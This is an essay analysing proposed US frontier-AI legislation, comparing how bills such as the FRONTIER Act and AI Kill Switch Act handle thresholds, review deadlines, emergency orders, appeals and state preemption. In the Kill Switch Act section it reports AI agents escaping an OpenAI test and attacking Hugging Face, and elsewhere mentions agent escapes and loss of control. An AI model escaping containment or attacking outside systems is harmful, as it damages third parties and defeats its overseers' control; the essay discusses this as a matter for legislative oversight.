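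A rule needs a more precise definition than a slogan provides. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), one part of the definition in Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's proposed ban covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A court would have to decide whether that includes a model that beats most mathematicians but can't reliably run a small shop. Drafters who weren't rushed could choose a test and find out whether it works.

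Publishing a draft early also lets critics find mistakes. Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised them for inviting criticism and using it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still found that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

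The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also contains a mistake that looks like the result of haste and that a careful reader could fix in an afternoon. Section 2 numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but later sections refer to them by letter, such as "subsection (l)". A judge could probably work out that *l*, the twelfth letter, means definition 12. But one of these references is in the clause that lets an official change which models the law covers, and a company that wanted to escape coverage could argue about it for months.

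A draft written early may fit the last incident better than the next one. Separate drafts for stolen model weights, escaped agents and AI-assisted biological attacks would help. Legislators also need drafts of their own, because companies can afford to write good ones, as Anthropic's outline shows.

### Thresholds that someone can change

A threshold in a statute stays the same until Congress changes it, so several bills would let an agency update theirs. The FRONTIER Act's main threshold is 10^26 computing operations, including any later training. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it.

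This contradicts the same section's instruction that the Under Secretary set the threshold to cover the models that pose catastrophic risks, taking into account improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. An Under Secretary who saw this happening would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower it.

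The sponsors may have wanted to stop officials from extending the law to universities and small companies. That's a reasonable worry, but as a result an agency can correct a rule that covers too much but not one that covers too little, and lobbying already pushes toward narrower rules.

The bill's financial thresholds have a similar gap. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that had spent $20 billion but hadn't yet sold anything wouldn't count as large. It would have to report critical incidents, but it wouldn't need to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. The Under Secretary could raise the $50 million figure but couldn't remove it.

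Letting officials move a threshold in both directions would solve this, but it would also make the law easier to weaken. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so an administration that disliked the law could try to raise the threshold until the law covered almost nobody. Under the July text, it would have to invite public comments and then wait 180 days for the change to take effect. Congress could also set a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27, and let the agency move the threshold only within it. If the range turned out to be wrong, Congress would have to act again.

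A capability threshold is less likely to become outdated than one based on model size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would have an agency write regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" for the models it covers. The agency could then respond to dangers unrelated to size, but developers wouldn't know whether the law applied to them until the agency finished the regulations. De Mooy wants the government to publish at least the categories of capability that trigger a review.

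### Deadlines and defaults

A review deadline is useful only if the law also specifies what happens if the reviewer misses it. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, specifies both. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to let the NSA examine a covered model before release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

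Default release works badly if reviewers can't keep up. Suppose developers submit 48 models a year, 5% of them are dangerous, and the NSA has the staff to finish only 36 reviews. The other 12 would reach the public unexamined, and on average 0.6 of them would be dangerous. If reviews catch 80% of dangerous models, the 36 reviews would miss about 0.4 on average. In this example, the staff shortage would let through more dangerous models than errors in the tests would.

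Under the opposite default, no model could go on sale without a completed review, so the same 12 models a year would join a queue. A developer that submitted a model after one year would wait four months for its review to begin, and one that submitted after two years would wait eight. Almost all of the waiting models would be harmless. Officials could also punish a company by delaying its review, without making a decision that a court could examine.

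The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed review by CAISI, the American testing body, would bind developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". More money for reviewers would therefore improve safety more than a longer deadline would. Until Congress provides that money, the reviewers could give every model a short first test and spend the rest of their time on those that raise concerns. If a model raised serious concerns, its developer could release it to trusted partners instead of the public at the deadline.

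Developers could also exploit default release by submitting several models at once, or by answering questions slowly. The law could start the review period only when the reviewers have working access and all the documents they need. But then officials could delay a release by asking for one more document, so the law would have to list what a complete submission must include.

### Reasons, appeals and courts

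Michelle De Mooy proposed five questions in August to test the government's secret review framework. She wanted a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress to be able to answer all of them. They are also a good test of emergency powers, and the table uses them to compare Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic with an emergency order under the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| De Mooy's question | The June letter | A FRONTIER Act emergency order |
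|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Lutnick named two models without giving a standard | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes |
| How long can it last, and what happens then? | "Until further notice" | It lapses after 45 days; a final order lasts 90 days and needs a new written finding for each renewal |
| Who gets access, and by what criteria? | Lutnick approved over 100 institutions without published criteria | The order can exempt particular users, but the bill has no criteria for choosing them |
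| What can a developer do about a mistake? | No clear procedure for appeal | Ask for a hearing, then go to court after a final order |
| What will the public learn? | Mostly what Anthropic and the press revealed | Final orders, with redactions; Congress sees the first order within three days |

The bill does much better on four of the five questions. Before issuing a first order, the Commerce Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. At the hearing, he would have to show the developer his evidence and justify the order. He would also have to state in every order what would end it. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had a much better idea in June of what to fix.

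The third question is still open. De Mooy argues that choosing who may use a restricted model amounts to industrial policy without accountability, and that small firms and researchers will rarely be able to negotiate access. The sponsors could deal with this by requiring published criteria and letting any organisation that meets them apply.

Courts could review most challenges only late in the process. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review the first order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have another 30 days to decide. The June controls lasted 18 days, so an order of the same length would probably end before a court could review it. If the Secretary let the first order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final one, a court might never review it.

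Congress could require court approval instead. For example, officials could suspend a model for seven days on their own authority, but would then need a judge's permission to continue. This would force them to produce evidence while it still mattered. But judges know little about frontier models, much of the evidence may be secret, and a cautious judge might believe whichever side predicts the worse disaster. Ordinary review has a milder form of the same problem. Under the July text, a judge would ask only whether the Secretary's decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether it was right.

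The bill would also make these orders the only legal way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop officials from using export controls for this purpose, as they may have done in June. An official could still try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as access by foreign spies. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, so the clause would need a companion rule requiring officials to state the grounds for every restriction on a model.

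### Reports that people can use

Published reports help legislators notice that a rule is failing. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She would let officials keep technical findings secret, but not the fact that a review had taken place. Such disclosures would have answered some of the basic questions the public still has about the August 2026 framework.

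Under the FRONTIER Act, the first yearly summary of incidents, with names removed, would be due in January 2028. Developers would also publish their audits and assessments. They could redact trade secrets and details of their safeguards, but would have to say what kind of information was missing and why. The Under Secretary could see the full versions. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat it. But outsiders can't correct a rule using a report that is missing its most useful pages, as they saw with METR's study of Anthropic.

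Information alone doesn't give anyone the power to act on it. If a verification organisation found a serious weakness that was not yet an imminent danger, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The July text sets no specific penalty for refusing to fix the weakness. Fathom wants the government to be able to step in earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". That would let officials act on such weaknesses, but it would also give them more chances to interfere when the danger was doubtful.

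### Expiry dates and late starts

Legislators often renew temporary powers without learning much about them, as they did with Britain's terrorism laws and the PATRIOT Act. An expiry date works better if it falls shortly after a public report and applies to bans, but not to the duties that produce the report. Legislators can reinstate a lapsed ban, but nobody can reconstruct three years of incidents that companies didn't record. Expiry dates also weaken compliance as they approach, since a company has little reason to build an expensive system for a rule with six months left.

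De Mooy suggests a different kind of sunset clause, which would send the government's review powers back to Congress if officials repeatedly failed to report on them. An agency that wanted to keep its powers would have a strong reason to publish. But an administration that disliked the law could end it by not publishing. The clause would be safer if it suspended only the power to restrict models and left developers' duties in force.

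Congress can also delay a duty until it's needed. A law could require extra containment once a model completes a simulated attack as hard as AISI's Zero Energy. Developers of weaker models wouldn't have to pay for that containment, and Congress wouldn't have to guess what year the danger will appear. But someone has to run the test, and a company that doesn't want the duty has a reason not to test thoroughly. The revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Deciding when human involvement has become "little" could be as difficult as setting a capability threshold.

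The July text sensibly avoids imposing a duty before anyone can carry it out. The largest developers would have to hire a verification organisation within a year after the government first licenses one that has room for a client, whereas the EU's high-risk duties had a fixed start date. But the duty might never start, because an Under Secretary who didn't want outside assessments could license nobody. The bill therefore needs a date by which the government must do the assessments itself if no private body qualifies.

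Lau and colleagues report that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the draft SAFE AI Act in November. Its emergency powers would begin almost at once, while most duties would take effect after 18 months. Companies and agencies could use that time to find out which requirements don't work. If a crisis came before then, officials would have a power designed for AI instead of having to rely on export law. But the government would have its strongest power when it had the least information, because developers wouldn't yet have to do most of the reporting and testing. Written reasons and a quick hearing therefore matter more in the first 18 months than afterwards.

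### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly connected its models to the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow down or stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* adds that companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and preserve the model's weights and activity records. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

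The bill might not have applied to the breach that made it famous. It covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model. According to Broadband Breakfast, a covered incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail), and the breach began in one of OpenAI's own tests. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked a real company. That might overcome the testing exclusion, but the model would still be unreleased.

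The dates suggest that this mistake wasn't made in a hurry. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting stamp of 13 July at 1:07 p.m. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) notes that this was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The sponsors therefore already had a text, and they used the breach to explain why Congress should pass it. This is another case where a plan was prepared for a slightly different problem, and it shows that drafting in advance is of limited use if nobody checks the draft against the event.

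The exclusion for testing usually makes sense. Testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and DHS would learn little from thousands of reports about agents that misbehaved inside a sealed simulation. A better version would exclude a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. The bill could also cover models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this, because it counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical incident and has no general exclusion for tests. Developers would have to report such an incident within 72 hours. After the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam also tried to add model containment rules to that bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

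The Kill Switch Act's revenue test could also cause problems. The Act covers an operator only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If officials counted each model separately, a new model couldn't be covered at release, and a better one would probably have replaced it by the following year. Counting a company's whole family of models together would fix this.

### Room for states to fill the gaps

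A state can fill a gap in federal law while Congress debates, unless the federal law forbids it. The July text would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the main targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children.

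This restriction applies to all AI developers, including those too small for the federal duties. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations would be below the federal threshold, and no state could make it report an escaped agent. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold, more models would fall into this gap. The July text sets no end date for the restriction. The June draft's restriction on state laws was broader, but it would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

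In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks its restrictions on states would make it do more harm than good. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports an objection from Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the draft would turn today's floor on state rules "into a federal ceiling".

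The proposal in Trahan's November summary would replace the ceiling with a floor, so states could keep stricter laws but not weaker ones. Ted Lieu also says he would reject a ceiling. A floor lets California fix a gap that Congress missed, and gives Congress evidence about whether the fix works. However, developers would have to follow several sets of rules, and lawyers would disagree about which of two differently worded laws is stricter. For incident reports, states could reduce the extra work by accepting the federal form and adding questions to it.

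### How the proposals compare, and whether they can pass

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is one of the proposals for embedded evaluators. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said the law should require every company to have them. He argued in October that profit and global competition make voluntary commitments inadequate, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Monitors could spot a badly designed rule sooner than a yearly audit would, if the law guarantees their access and someone other than the company has the power to replace them.

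| Proposal | Main control | What makes mistakes easier to correct | What makes them harder to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Safety frameworks, outside assessments, emergency orders | Orders expire, and the Secretary must give reasons and hold a hearing on request | Officials can't widen coverage, and states can't fill the gaps |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | The same approach, with duties for AI that helps build AI | Stricter state laws survive | Rules may differ between states |
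| MONITOR Act | Independent monitors, as Schiff has proposed | Monitors can notice problems early | Monitors learn little if their access is weak |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Emergency and pacing powers, then wider duties | 18 months to test most duties | The strongest powers start first |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release | A fixed deadline, with release if the government misses it | Overworked reviewers let models through |
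| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down, and orders to do so | DHS writes the detailed rules | The gaps for tests and internal models are in the bill itself |
| Anthropic's outline | Testing, embedded evaluators, waiting periods | States and courts can still act | Officials can extend the waiting period |

None of these is close to becoming law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November, Trahan was still rewriting the bill, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. She may go ahead without him. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by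 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The new Congress will be friendlier, with Democrats holding 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. A bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join if every Democrat voted for it. But Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks this will be hard at today's level of concern, unless the sponsors weaken the rules until they do little.

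Rules that produce information have the best chance of being adopted. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena's outlet that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. Wiblin sees unclear signs that large majorities support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches. An outright ban, or a power to slow development, would probably require a change of mind by the president or another frightening incident.

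Congress could also attach AI provisions to a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin recommends this mainly as a way to fund CAISI. The approach suits funding because a budget that is too large or too small is easy to change the next year. It is riskier to pass a shutdown power or a limit on state laws this way. Negotiators often settle such bills late and in private, and few members read every page, so a drafting error, such as a reference to a subsection that doesn't exist, could easily become law.
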